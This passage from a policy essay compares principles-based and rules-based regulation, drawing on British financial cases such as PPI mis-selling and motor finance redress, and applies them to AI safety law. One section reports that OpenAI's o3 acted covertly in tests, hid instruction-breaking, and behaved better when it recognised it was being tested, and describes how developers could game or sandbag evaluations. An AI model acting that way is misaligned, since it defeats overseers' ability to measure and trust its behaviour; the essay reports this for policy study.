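Principles seem to reward well-run companies in other ways. In 2017, Folsom and colleagues found that earnings were more informative to investors when a company's accounts depended more on principles-based standards, which suggests that many managers use their discretion to describe the business more accurately. Wan, Drum and Liu (2022), in *The Relationship between Principles-based Accounting Rules and Audit Fees*, found that auditors charged less when a company's standards were more principles-based, and that the saving was larger for companies with stronger corporate governance. The link with audit fees is a correlation, and companies subject to simpler standards may also have simpler businesses, but it fits the idea that diligent firms benefit more from discretion.

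In Schantl and Wagenhofer's model (*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, 2021), principles produce more useful reports than rules but are harder to enforce, so which is better depends partly on the size of the penalties.

### Vagueness wears off

A vague word may deter gaming when it is new but lose this effect as lawyers get used to it. Raskolnikov (2017) describes how this happens in *Probabilistic Compliance*. Lawyers who advise on the same phrase tend to converge on a shared reading even when the government issues no guidance. Their clients then press them to accept slightly less effort as sufficient, because it is cheaper. Unless the government intervenes, the accepted reading keeps getting looser, and clients take positions that are less and less likely to survive a challenge.

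In American tax law, officials eventually replaced a vague standard with a precise rule. In 2004 Congress penalised companies that moved their legal home abroad, often to cut their tax bills, but spared those with "substantial business activities" in the new country. Officials first explained the phrase with a list of factors, some examples and a safe harbour, and then tried a list of factors alone. The final version, issued in 2015, instead requires at least 25 per cent of the group's employees, pay, assets and income to be in the new country. Companies can still plan around this threshold, but they can no longer argue that a smaller share, such as 10 per cent, is substantial.

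Raskolnikov says a regulator can stop the drift by clarifying the law or by announcing that the question is still open. In his simulations, greater certainty generally leads to more compliance. This doesn't contradict McBarnet, because Raskolnikov defines compliance as the chance that the authorities would accept a position as lawful, and a lease of 74 per cent is fully compliant by that definition.

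### Known tests and unknown tests for AI models

Suppose a law required a developer to run a specific safety test and reach a fixed score before releasing a model. A careless developer could train the model on the test's questions or close copies of them, try many versions and report the best result, or submit a different version from the one it sells. If the test measures a dangerous ability, such as hacking, the developer wants a low score and can get one by giving the model poor instructions and too little time.

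Some gaming already happens in public rankings. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, in Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. That version came second, while the one Meta released to the public ranked 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper led by Shivalika Singh, later reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the ranking before the launch. The ranking measured popularity, and Meta had no legal duty to do well on it. A legal pass mark might therefore attract more gaming, or might deter it if officials treated entering a different model from the one released as fraud.

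Models can also do better on a test because they recognise it as one. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that a new kind of training had cut the share of tests in which OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly, for example by hiding that it had broken an instruction, from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this made covert behaviour rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, and a developer that wanted only a good score would have no reason to find out how much.

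A duty only to assess risk well gives developers no set test to train for. A developer that trained its model for one test could still fall short, because an official could ask why it had ignored a better one. The EU's requirement to use "state of the art" methods works this way, at least on paper. But letting a developer choose its own test is very different from hiding the test from it. Ederer and colleagues' result depends on an examiner who picks what counts. Under an open duty, the developer usually picks the tests, decides how hard to try and writes the report. California's law also leaves the content of the safety protocol to the developer. A careless developer can then choose an undemanding test and defend it as a professional judgement.

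Vague rules can also fail firms that want to do well but don't know how. The argument that vagueness prevents gaming assumes that people know how to serve a rule's purpose but would rather not, so they have to try if they can't tell exactly what will be checked. In an editing experiment by Boussalis and colleagues, specific instructions produced better work, which suggests that some people are willing but need guidance. A new developer with a small safety team may not know how long to test, which tools to give the model or what counts as a failure, and would learn this from a published protocol. The protocol would also set a minimum level of effort that a careless developer could not dispute.

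Officials can meet both concerns by listing the hazards, setting a minimum amount of testing time and expert help, and then running their own unpublished tests on the model that the developer sells. The EU's AI Office has the power to obtain access to models for this purpose. A diligent developer would know what to work on and would have little to fear from the unpublished tests, as long as they were reliable enough not to fail careful work by chance. It could also use a better method than the published minimum and expect officials to recognise it. A careless developer could no longer prepare for one known test or design its own.

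Without outside testing, open-ended criteria mostly help careless firms, because nobody challenges their choice of test until something goes wrong. Even unpublished tests will lose much of their value if models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, so officials would have to make the tests resemble ordinary use.

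## Being judged afterwards: principles in British financial regulation

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated Britain's banks, insurers and brokers until 2013, relied on principles more openly than almost any other regulator of its time. Its eleven Principles for Business applied to every firm, alongside a rulebook of several thousand pages. Officials decided much of what the Principles required only after firms had acted, so a firm could follow every specific rule and still learn years later that it had fallen short. This could cost firms a great deal, as when British lenders repaid about £38 billion to customers who had bought payment protection insurance.

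### Fined without breaking a specific rule

In 2004, five Citigroup traders in London used a computer program to sell €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion of them at lower prices. Black explains that the trades disrupted several markets but broke no specific rule. The FSA nevertheless fined the bank £4 million and took back its profit of almost £10 million for breaching the Principles on due care and risk control. The FSA had originally said it would not punish firms on the basis of the Principles alone.

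Black sees the case as a good argument for principles. The rulebook's writers had not foreseen such a strategy, so a regulator with only specific rules could not have acted. Careful firms also had some protection, because the FSA had to prove that a firm was at fault before punishing it for breaching a Principle.

In April 2007 the FSA published its plans for a more principles-based approach, which was fashionable at the time. The US Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, suggested that his country should move towards the British model. The FSA cut its money-laundering rules to two pages. Its largest project, Treating Customers Fairly, turned one Principle into six outcomes that firms had to achieve, such as giving suitable advice and selling products that performed as customers had been led to expect.

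Supervisors examined how firms designed, marketed and sold products and handled complaints. Black describes this as far from light-touch regulation. Firms still struggled to find out what the FSA wanted because it spread its views across speeches, policy papers and case studies. Compliance staff searched each speech for hints.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that relied heavily on short-term borrowing in financial markets. Those markets froze in August 2007. The next month its depositors queued to withdraw their savings, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which Black quotes, found a "substantial failure of regulation". The committee mainly criticised the FSA's risk-based supervision, the system for deciding how closely to watch each firm, rather than the wording of the Principles.

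The FSA's internal audit reached a similar view in March 2008. Supervisors had left up to three years between full assessments of the bank, the longest interval the system allowed, and had not drawn up a programme for reducing its risks. Staff turnover was high, and managers did too little to check the quality of the work.

Northern Rock also met its precise capital requirement. In June 2007 the FSA let it calculate that requirement by a new method, which reduced the capital it needed, and the bank announced a higher dividend the following month. The capital rule mainly guarded against loans going bad, but Northern Rock failed because it could not replace its short-term borrowing, so more rules of the same kind would not have saved it.

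In March 2009 Adair Turner, the FSA's chairman, published a review of the wider crisis. He wrote that the FSA had assumed markets largely correct themselves and that a firm's own managers are best placed to judge its risks, and he called for much more intrusive supervision. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said the same month that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles".

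Sants blamed the principles, but the official findings mostly describe a regulator that did not look closely enough. In *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (2010), the Canadian legal scholar Cristie Ford argued that principles can work if the regulator has enough staff, information and expertise to challenge what firms tell it, and if it hears from people outside the industry. The American experience supports her. The United States had more detailed securities rules and, according to research that Black cites, spent far more on enforcement relative to the size of its markets, but its banks failed too.

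But the two kinds of failure are partly connected. A principle leaves more of the interpretation to the firm than a precise rule does, so an understaffed regulator depends more on the firm's judgement.

### The rules for selling payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's loan repayments if, for example, the borrower loses their job or is too ill to work. Lenders often sold it for a single premium, which they added to the loan and charged interest on. Borrowers who repaid the loan early could lose the cover and get back much less than the unused share of the premium.

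The FSA took over the regulation of insurance sales in 2005 and wrote detailed rules for them. According to the High Court's judgment in *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority* (2011), a seller meeting a customer in person had to hand over a written policy summary and a statement of the price before the sale. The seller also had to tell the customer that it was important to read the summary, especially the part on exclusions. A separate rule required firms to take "reasonable steps" to communicate in a way that was clear, fair and not misleading. Principle 7 imposed almost the same duty without the words "reasonable steps".

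In 2006 the industry and the FSA agreed that the summary would illustrate how small the refund could be. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints against financial firms, rejected a complaint about refunds that year because the loan agreement and the summary had both mentioned the limit. The banks' lawyers later told the court that the Ombudsman had begun to decide such cases differently from about 2007. They produced three decisions in which the firm's summary seemed to follow the rules. In one of them, the summary also followed the 2006 agreement. The Ombudsman had ruled against the firm each time, finding that the customer had not received clear enough information to make an informed choice.

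In the year ending March 2009, the Ombudsman upheld 89 per cent of PPI complaints. Satisfied customers rarely complain, so this figure cannot be taken as the share of all sales that were bad. But in July 2008 the Ombudsman's chairman had written to the FSA about "widespread and regular failure" to follow the FSA's rules and insurance law, and had said that only a tiny fraction of those entitled to compensation had complained.

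The FSA responded in August 2010 with a policy statement on how firms should handle complaints about past sales. An accompanying letter listed common failings and linked each to the Principles or to specific rules. One failing was not explaining the refund terms clearly and in good time. The FSA said that putting important information in writing was not enough if the sale was made mainly by talking. If a sale was substantially flawed, the firm had to assume that the customer would not have bought the policy without those flaws, unless there was evidence to the contrary.

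A lender that had trained its staff to hand over the summary and say "please read this" could therefore have met the detailed disclosure rule and still owe compensation. The FSA replied that it had always told firms that the Principles could require more than the detailed rules.

### The banks' challenge

The British Bankers' Association asked the High Court to declare the policy statement unlawful. It argued that the Principles could not lead to compensation, because customers could not sue a firm for breaching them. It also argued that once the FSA had written specific rules to implement a Principle, it could not use that Principle to "contradict or augment" those rules. Finally, it argued that the FSA had to handle industry-wide compensation through a procedure in the Financial Services and Markets Act that contained safeguards for firms.

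In April 2011 the judge, Duncan Ouseley, rejected all three arguments. On the first, he held that the ban on lawsuits did not stop the Ombudsman from considering the Principles. The Ombudsman had to decide what was "fair and reasonable", and could hardly do so without them.

On the second, he called the Principles "the ever present substrata to which the specific rules are added". The FSA accepted that a Principle could not contradict a specific rule. The judge took this to mean that a Principle could not demand something the rule forbade or forbid something it required. A Principle could lawfully demand more on matters the rules did not cover. The rules did not specify whether a salesperson who described a policy's benefits also had to describe its drawbacks, so the Principles could require it.

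The FSA's best examples were of sales that would be allowed if only the specific rules applied. Firms could sell a policy to someone who could never claim on it or, when they gave no advice, a policy that cost more than it could ever pay out. The banks answered that the Principle requiring integrity would cover the first case. The judge thought that if one Principle could fill the gap, there was no reason to exclude the others.

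The judge held that the rule containing the words "reasonable steps" did not limit Principle 7, which lacked them. Even a careful firm could therefore take reasonable steps to be clear, fail anyway and owe the customer compensation. In Shavell's terms, this moved the law from a negligence rule towards strict liability, although the FSA still had to prove fault before it could fine the firm.

The Ombudsman may never have ruled against a firm that had followed every specific rule. His lawyer said he knew of no such case among tens of thousands. The judge found the decisions he saw too loosely reasoned to tell, and added that the Ombudsman would have to explain any such ruling properly. After 2011, firms knew that following every specific rule was not a complete defence, but most of those that paid had probably broken one as well.

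### What it cost

In 2010 the FSA expected its measures to cost firms a few billion pounds over several years. Two weeks after the judgment, Lloyds Banking Group alone set aside £3.2 billion for its customers, and the banks soon dropped their plan to appeal. In total, firms paid out about £38 billion.

Much of the difference came from the number of people who claimed. Claims companies advertised heavily, and the presumption about flawed sales made it easier for customers to win. The law also changed again. In 2011 the Court of Appeal held, in a case against the lender Black Horse, that keeping a very large commission secret did not make a loan unfair, partly because the FSA's rules did not require lenders to disclose it. The Supreme Court overruled that decision in 2014 in favour of Susan Plevin, a borrower whose £5,780 premium had been 71.8 per cent commission. Lenders that had followed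 the disclosure rules now owed money to another group of customers, despite the earlier decision in lenders' favour.

In 2017 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had replaced the FSA as the regulator of firms' conduct, told firms to presume that a relationship was unfair if more than half the premium was commission. The threshold was precise, but the FCA set it years after lenders had made the sales it applied to.

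### Were careful sellers spared?

The PPI process was meant to distinguish careful firms from careless ones. Firms and the Ombudsman had to judge each complaint on its facts, and the FSA clarified in November 2010 that a common failing did not automatically mean that a sale had broken a rule or Principle. The Ombudsman's published figures later showed that the share of PPI complaints it upheld varied widely between lenders.

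From 2012 the Ombudsman charged firms up to £850 for each PPI case beyond a small free allowance, even when the firm won. Most claims were for no more than £1,000 to £2,000, so winning could cost a lender almost as much as losing a small case. A diligent lender received far fewer justified complaints, but it had little protection from unjustified ones.

Firms that stopped selling PPI early avoided compensation for later sales but were still liable for earlier ones. HSBC stopped selling PPI through its branches at the end of 2007, more than a year before the FSA asked firms to withdraw single-premium policies sold with unsecured loans. It still paid billions of pounds. Lloyds sold PPI until 2010 and set aside about £22 billion in total, but it was a much bigger seller, so the difference between the two banks does not measure how much HSBC saved by stopping early.

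A hypothetical policy shows why few lenders stopped sooner. Suppose a lender charges £1,000 and keeps £700 after paying the insurer. If the Ombudsman upholds a complaint eight years later, the lender repays the £1,000 plus simple interest at the Ombudsman's usual rate of 8 per cent a year, a total of £1,640. If the lender gives that future cost its full weight, it gains by selling as long as the chance of repayment is below 43 per cent. If it discounts future costs by 10 per cent a year, the £1,640 counts as only about £765 today, and it gains by selling unless repayment is more than about 91 per cent likely.

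Delay therefore weakened a very large penalty, and the penalties that came sooner were small. In October 2008 the FSA fined Alliance & Leicester £7 million for its PPI sales over the previous three years. The bank had sold about 210,000 policies at an average price of £1,265, so the fine came to roughly £33 a policy.

### The Consumer Duty

The FCA tried to bring this judgement forward with the Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023 for products on sale and a year later for those no longer sold. It added a twelfth Principle, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must also act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. As with the other Principles, customers cannot sue for a breach.

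Two features of the Duty address the PPI problem. Firms must monitor what happens to their customers and fix problems as they find them, so a firm should learn that a product is failing before years of sales have built up. The FCA also says in its guidance, which runs to more than a hundred pages, that it will judge a firm by what the firm knew or should have known at the time, not with hindsight.

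The FCA moved faster on guaranteed asset protection insurance than the FSA had on PPI. This insurance covers the gap between what a motor insurer pays for a written-off car and what the owner paid or still owes. In 2023 the FCA warned that only 6 per cent of premiums went back to customers in claims. Firms with about 80 per cent of the market agreed to pause sales in early 2024, within months of the warning. The FSA, by contrast, asked firms to withdraw single-premium PPI policies more than three years after it first published criticisms of how PPI was sold. The Duty does not fully explain the faster response, because the FCA relied partly on older rules about fair value.

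Every firm had to pay to prepare for the Duty, including those that already treated customers well. Before the Duty began, the FCA estimated that firms would spend about £0.7 billion to £2.4 billion preparing for it. When the FCA reviewed the yearly reports that firms' boards must approve, it found that some lacked good data on customers' outcomes, so a firm can evidently produce the report without learning much about its customers.

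The FCA has since reduced some of the burden. In 2025 it stopped expecting each firm to appoint a board member as "champion" for the Duty, withdrew older guidance and announced plans to clarify how far the Duty applies to firms that deal mainly with other professionals. These changes remove paperwork but leave open what counts as a good enough outcome, the question that worried PPI sellers.

### Motor finance

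Most of the car loans now at issue were made before the Duty took effect. Car dealers arrange loans for their customers and receive commission from the lender. Under many of these arrangements, the dealer could choose the interest rate and earned more commission if the rate was higher. The FCA banned these discretionary commission arrangements in January 2021.

The vague requirement here comes from the Consumer Credit Act, not the Principles. Since April 2007 the Act has allowed courts to order a remedy if the relationship between a lender and a borrower is "unfair", without defining unfairness. In August 2025 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that secret commissions were automatically unlawful, but found that one borrower's relationship with his lender was unfair. The commission on his loan was about 55 per cent of the total cost of the credit.

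The FCA responded with the procedure that the banks had wanted the FSA to use for PPI. The High Court noted in 2011 that a scheme under that procedure can cover only losses for which a court would grant a remedy. Breaches of the Principles alone do not qualify, so the FCA had to rely on the unfairness test. The FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026) covers loans from April 2007 to November 2024 and estimates the total cost at £9.1 billion, including £7.5 billion in compensation. If customers claim on three-quarters of the 12.1 million eligible loans, as the FCA assumes, compensation will average about £830 for each loan claimed on.

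The scheme's rules specify what a fair lender should have told its customers. According to Mercedes-Benz Financial Services, a lender with a discretionary arrangement must have shown clearly and prominently that it would pay commission. It must also have given customers enough information to understand that the dealer could choose the interest rate in a way that affected the commission. The FCA wrote these conditions in March 2026, when the oldest loans they apply to were nearly 19 years old.

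The scheme excludes loans with no commission and those with commission of no more than £120 before April 2014 or £150 after it, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association. UK Finance warns that three other exclusions could be harder to prove. The law firm Slaughter and May expects carmakers' own finance companies to owe substantially less than under the FCA's first proposal if they have the evidence.

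For most loans, the scheme averages the commission and an estimate of the customer's loss, then adds interest. It estimates the loss by assuming that the interest rate was too high. For loans since April 2014 it reduces the rate by 17 per cent, so it treats a 10 per cent loan as if the rate should have been 8.3 per cent, whichever lender made it. Mercedes-Benz Financial Services, which lends to buyers of its parent company's cars, argues that this could overcompensate its customers because its business differs from that of independent lenders. It also objects that a court would expect the customer to prove deliberate concealment before allowing an old claim, while the scheme assumes concealment unless the lender shows otherwise. The FCA replies that non-disclosure was common across the market and that customers would find concealment very hard to prove.

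Mercedes-Benz has a strong interest in this argument because it has set aside as much as £400 million (Norman, 2026, *FCA 'worked backwards' to justify car finance redress, say lenders*). But judging an industry afterwards does have the drawback it complains about. Examining millions of old loans one by one would be slow and expensive, so the FCA used averages, which treat lenders with different practices alike.

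Three lenders and a consumer group have challenged the scheme, and the Upper Tribunal suspended parts of it in July 2026. The hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027, and lenders need not calculate or pay compensation until the case ends, according to Wraight (2026), in *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*. The FCA estimates that resolving the claims without a scheme would cost firms £6 billion more. The FCA has an interest in defending its own scheme, but case-by-case complaints can become expensive, as they did with PPI.

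The formula is still uncertain. While preparing its defence, the FCA found that it had wrongly classified some of the loans behind the interest-rate adjustment, according to Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026). The errors would change average compensation by less than £10, or about 1 per cent. But Wraight's *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors* (2026) reports that the FCA had told lenders they could settle early if their offers matched the scheme, and in November asked Barclays to pause its offers. A lender that tried to settle early found that the regulator's calculation might change.

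### Did uncertain liability make firms cautious?

The American legal scholar Steven Schwarcz predicted in 2008 that principles could make firms too careful. He argued that a firm that cannot predict when it will be liable will follow the strictest reading of a principle, as if it were a strict rule. He called this the "principles paradox" because the firm loses the flexibility that principles are supposed to offer. Black includes it among her own paradoxes as the compliance paradox. She adds that firms may become more alike, because regulators accept only certain practices or the same consultants advise everyone.

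Lenders selling PPI did not behave this way. The Principles required them to treat customers fairly and give clear information, but many read both requirements about as loosely as they could. Motor finance is a harder test of Schwarcz's prediction, because lenders had more warning. After the 2011 judgment and the Plevin case in 2014, they knew that courts and regulators could condemn undisclosed commission years later. Black Horse, the lender in the 2011 case, is one of Britain's largest car lenders. Many lenders still paid discretionary commission until the FCA banned it.

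Firms did show caution in their compliance systems. Black reports anecdotes of an "arms race" in which financial firms bought ever more expensive models from consultants to show that they treated customers fairly. Meanwhile, PPI complaints were multiplying. An industry can therefore overspend on evidence of fairness while undercomplying in its sales, the pattern of minimal compliance that the inspection game predicts.

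Schwarcz drew his examples from courts, where any breach may lead to a lawsuit. Lenders had less to fear from the FSA, which acted against relatively few firms and fined them modestly. In the Calfee and Craswell model, such weak enforcement removes the reason to add a safety margin.

Black's enforcement paradox explains part of the FSA's hesitation. Principles lose credibility unless the regulator enforces them, but if it punishes a practice it has watched for years, it will be accused of changing the rules retrospectively. The same problem arose before PPI, when an earlier regulator made firms review years of badly sold pensions. Black thinks it managed this only because it had the will and some political support. A weaker regulator delays, and the compensation bill is much larger by the time it acts.

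The second half of her paradox is that harsh enforcement drives firms to demand detailed rules, until little of the principle remains. The British record supports this. The FSA listed common failings in PPI sales, and the FCA later set a 50 per cent commission threshold. The motor finance scheme has its own conditions and formulas, and the FCA published further explanations in June 2026 after firms sent in queries. Much of this detail, however, concerns how firms should compensate customers for old sales, so it came too late to guide the staff who made them.

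Principles also seem to widen the gap between well-run and badly run firms. Black argues that they give a strong compliance department more influence but overload a weak one, whose staff must make difficult judgements without much authority. She cites a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 30 per cent of financial institutions said that their boards did not fully accept or understand the role of compliance. She also warns that firms may come to treat a breach as one more risk to price. Before 2009, a careless lender that made this calculation would have had reason to sell PPI.

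Compensation eventually changed firms' incentives, because it was thousands of times larger than the early fines. The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have no equivalent of the Ombudsman, who could order payment to one customer after another without proving fault. For these duties, the Act relies on capped fines for intentional or negligent breaches. A diligent AI developer is therefore less likely than a British lender to pay for conduct that seemed reasonable at the time, but a careless one also has less reason to fear what officials will decide years later.

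## The record a careful firm creates against itself

A lender in the motor finance scheme may escape a claim if it kept the paperwork showing what customers were told about commission. Records can also count against the firm that keeps them. An AI developer that tests its models thoroughly will find dangers, and its engineers will write them down. If a model later causes harm, lawyers and officials will ask what the developer knew. A developer that publishes a detailed safety policy also gives them a list of promises to check. A careless developer that tests and promises little leaves them less evidence.

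Vague duties increase this risk. If a rule requires a named test and a pass mark, a developer that passes has a defence whatever else is in its files. But if the rule requires "adequate" mitigation, an engineer's memo asking for another month of testing is evidence that the mitigation was inadequate, even if colleagues had good reasons to disagree.

### Whether it pays to look for a danger

Steven Shavell asked in 1992 whether liability gives firms a reason to find out how dangerous their activities are. Strict liability does, because a firm that will pay for the harm anyway gains by learning how to prevent it. Whether a negligence rule does depends on how courts treat risks the firm did not know about.

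Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a product has a hidden fault that would cause €100 million of harm, so the expected harm is €10 million. A firm can remove the fault only if it investigates first. A diligent firm spends €1 million on investigating and €10 million on removing the fault if it finds one, so its expected cost is €2 million. For a careless firm the figures are €5 million and €30 million, so its expected cost is €8 million. Investigating is worthwhile for society in both cases.

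| When the firm is liable | Expected bill if it does not look | Diligent firm (looking costs €2m) | Careless firm (looking costs €8m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For all harm | €10m | Looks | Looks |
| Only for faults it knew about | Nothing | Does not look | Does not look |
| If a court decides it should have looked, which is 50 per cent likely | €5m | Looks | Does not look |

In the last row, the diligent firm investigates if it thinks the chance that a court would condemn it for not investigating is above 20 per cent. The careless firm investigates only if it thinks that chance is above 80 per cent. A vague duty to investigate therefore affects the two firms differently, much as a vague standard of care does.

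The diligent firm is worse off if it cannot remove the fault completely. Suppose the repair leaves €20 million of possible harm, and the firm has to pay for that harm because it knew about it. Looking now costs €4 million on average, and the firm looks only if the chance of condemnation is above 40 per cent. If courts also triple the damages for a known danger, looking costs €8 million and the threshold rises to 80 per cent. The extra damages are meant to punish firms that ignored a danger, but they also fall on a firm that found one and reduced it by four-fifths.

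Jennifer Arlen showed in 1994 that a company has a similar problem when it polices its own staff. American companies are generally liable for crimes that employees commit at work for the company's benefit, even if managers forbade them. Internal policing deters some of these crimes, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the rest.

Suppose a company's employees break the law ten times a year, and the authorities discover one violation in ten and fine the company €10 million for each one they discover. The company's expected bill is €10 million a year. A good monitoring programme cuts the violations to six, but its reports and logs raise the chance of discovery to one in four, so the expected bill rises to €15 million. The company would save money by monitoring less. The programme would reduce the bill only if the fine for each violation fell by more than a third, which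 is why Arlen considered reducing penalties for companies that police themselves properly.

### When a regulator uses what the firm finds

*Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2025) models a firm that divides its resources between finishing a new product and researching the harm it might do. More research makes the product less likely to succeed. The paper illustrates the trade-off with OpenAI, which disbanded a team on long-term risks after promising it 20 per cent of the company's computing resources. In the model, a regulator can act only once the product is on sale. It can do its own research on the harm, fine the firm or ban the product once it knows the harm, and sometimes ban the product without proof of harm. It cares about consumers but not about the firm's profit.

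Figueroa and colleagues work out which fines, powers and budget would lead this regulator to make the best decisions for society, counting profit as well. Under those conditions, the firm does no research into harm.

Suppose a product is worth 60 to consumers and brings the firm a profit of 40. If the harm is equally likely to be 20 or 60, the average harm is 40, and a regulator that knows only this will leave the product on sale, so research could only expose the firm to a fine. Figueroa and colleagues prove that no combination of fines, powers and budget will make a firm do research when the expected harm is this small.

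If the harm is equally likely to be 40 or 200, the average is 120, and a regulator that can't learn more bans the product. This gives the firm a reason to investigate, because proof that the harm is only 40 would save its product. But the regulator will investigate as thoroughly as it should only if the fine transfers the firm's whole profit to consumers, and then the firm earns nothing whether or not it investigates.

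A lower fine restores the incentive to do research. If the fine is 10, a firm that proves the harm is 40 keeps 30. The harm is that low only half the time, so research that always gives an answer is worth 15 on average. A firm that leaves the work to a regulator that succeeds half the time expects 7.5. The firm will therefore do the research itself unless doing so more than halves its chance of finishing the product. If the regulator succeeded nine times in ten, leaving the work to it would be worth 13.5, and the firm would have little reason to do its own research. Figueroa and colleagues conclude that a regulator that wants firms to do research may need a smaller research budget than would otherwise be best, the power to ban products of unknown harm, and some leniency towards firms that reveal their findings.

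The model leaves out two things that matter for AI. It assumes a product like asbestos, which a firm can't easily make safer once it knows the harm, whereas an AI developer can often retrain its system or restrict its use. The model also assumes that every finding becomes public. Figueroa and colleagues think that letting the firm keep quiet would have an ambiguous effect. A regulator suspicious of silence would be more cautious, which could either make research less attractive or give the firm a reason to do it and publish the results.

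Neither the EU nor California bans a model because its dangers are unknown, so developers are closer to the first case, in which research can only bring trouble. The EU requires providers to assess risks but still lets them decide how thoroughly to do it.

### Ford, General Motors and the duty to report

The best-known American case about a firm's own tests is *Grimshaw v Ford Motor Company*, which a California appeals court decided in 1981. A car hit a stalled Ford Pinto from behind on a freeway, and the fire killed the driver and badly burned her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could fail at about 20 miles an hour, and its engineers knew of repairs that cost a few dollars a car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

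The design was defective whether or not Ford had tested it, so Ford would probably have owed compensation anyway. But punitive damages required proof that its managers had consciously disregarded the danger, and the tests helped prove that. Ford had tested the design carefully but did not take enough care in responding to the results.

American consumer product law is meant to stop firms from solving this problem by staying ignorant or silent. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect. It may first take up to ten working days to investigate. The law treats the company as knowing what a reasonable firm would have found by taking due care, so failing to investigate is a poor defence. The company may also report a product while denying that it is defective,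 which makes the report less damaging in a later lawsuit.

The commission does punish late reports. In 2023 the exercise company Peloton agreed to pay $19 million, mostly for its delay in reporting that one of its treadmills was pulling people, pets and objects underneath it. By the time it reported, it knew of more than 150 such incidents, including the death of a child. That year a jury also convicted two executives who had delayed reporting dehumidifiers that caught fire. They were the first individuals convicted of this offence, and a judge later sentenced each to more than three years in prison.

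Some firms respond by controlling what their staff write. In 2014 the US road safety regulator published a General Motors training presentation from 2008, as part of a settlement over ignition switches that could cut a car's engine and disable its airbags. In the presentation, the company warned engineers against words such as "defect" and suggested "does not perform to design" instead. Advice like this protects a company in court but makes it harder for an engineer to convince managers that a problem is urgent.

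### Meta's research on teenagers

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, employed researchers to study how its products affected young people. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked some of their work, including a finding that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three of the teenage girls who had them. Many lawsuits followed, and several reached trial in 2026.

On 24 March a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set a penalty of $375 million. According to Lee (2026), in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, jurors examined internal correspondence and reports and considered whether specific statements about safety by Mark Zuckerberg and two other executives had misled users. According to MLex, the state mainly argued that Meta's public assurances contradicted internal findings it had kept secret. DW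 reports that the state had sought $2.2 billion and that Meta said it would appeal.

A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child, according to ABA Journal (2026). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). The largest case opened in August, when a group of states accused Meta of hiding its research. The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026) reports that the court heard about a document describing teenagers as "hooked".

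Eight days after that report, Meta ended the trial and settled the claims of 47 states by agreeing to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The Guardian's *Meta settles major US trial over teen social media addiction* (2026) gives the sum as "up to" $17 billion. In October, Meta also settled with a teenager during another trial (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026)).

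These outcomes do not show that research alone makes a firm liable. The New Mexico case also relied on state investigators who posed as children online and on executives' public statements. A company that had published its findings, or made no reassuring statements, would have faced a weaker deception case, but it would still have faced the claim that it knew of a danger and did too little.

Meta's managers may have drawn a different lesson. According to court filings made public in November 2025, Meta ended a study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said the study's method was flawed. In September 2025, current and former employees had told the US Congress that company lawyers restricted research on children's safety in virtual reality after the 2021 leak and suggested putting sensitive studies under legal privilege.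 Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022. If the employees are right, Meta did what the models predict and looked less for harm once its findings had become a liability.

### Promises as a yardstick

The FTC, the American consumer protection regulator, can act against a firm for a deceptive claim even if the firm did not intend to deceive. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. From the late 1990s the FTC used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In most cases no federal law had required these companies to publish a policy, and a company that promised nothing was harder to pursue.

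Firms now gain less by making no promises. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog found in 2014 that the FTC had moved from enforcing companies' explicit promises towards enforcing general expectations of good practice. But breaking a promise can still be very costly once the FTC has turned it into an order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an order that had followed earlier misleading statements about privacy.

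California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety protocol but lets them choose how precise it is. One developer might promise that five outside experts will test every new model for two weeks, while another promises "appropriate" outside testing. If the first accidentally misses its target on one release in twenty, it has a 40 per cent chance of at least one clear violation over ten releases. The second could do less testing on every release without ever clearly violating its protocol.

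The statute also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a developer follows its protocol. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but not departures from the protocol. An official finding that a developer ignored its own safety rules could cost it much more in later lawsuits than the statute's small penalties, because American courts often let juries consider a company's internal rules as evidence of what care was reasonable.

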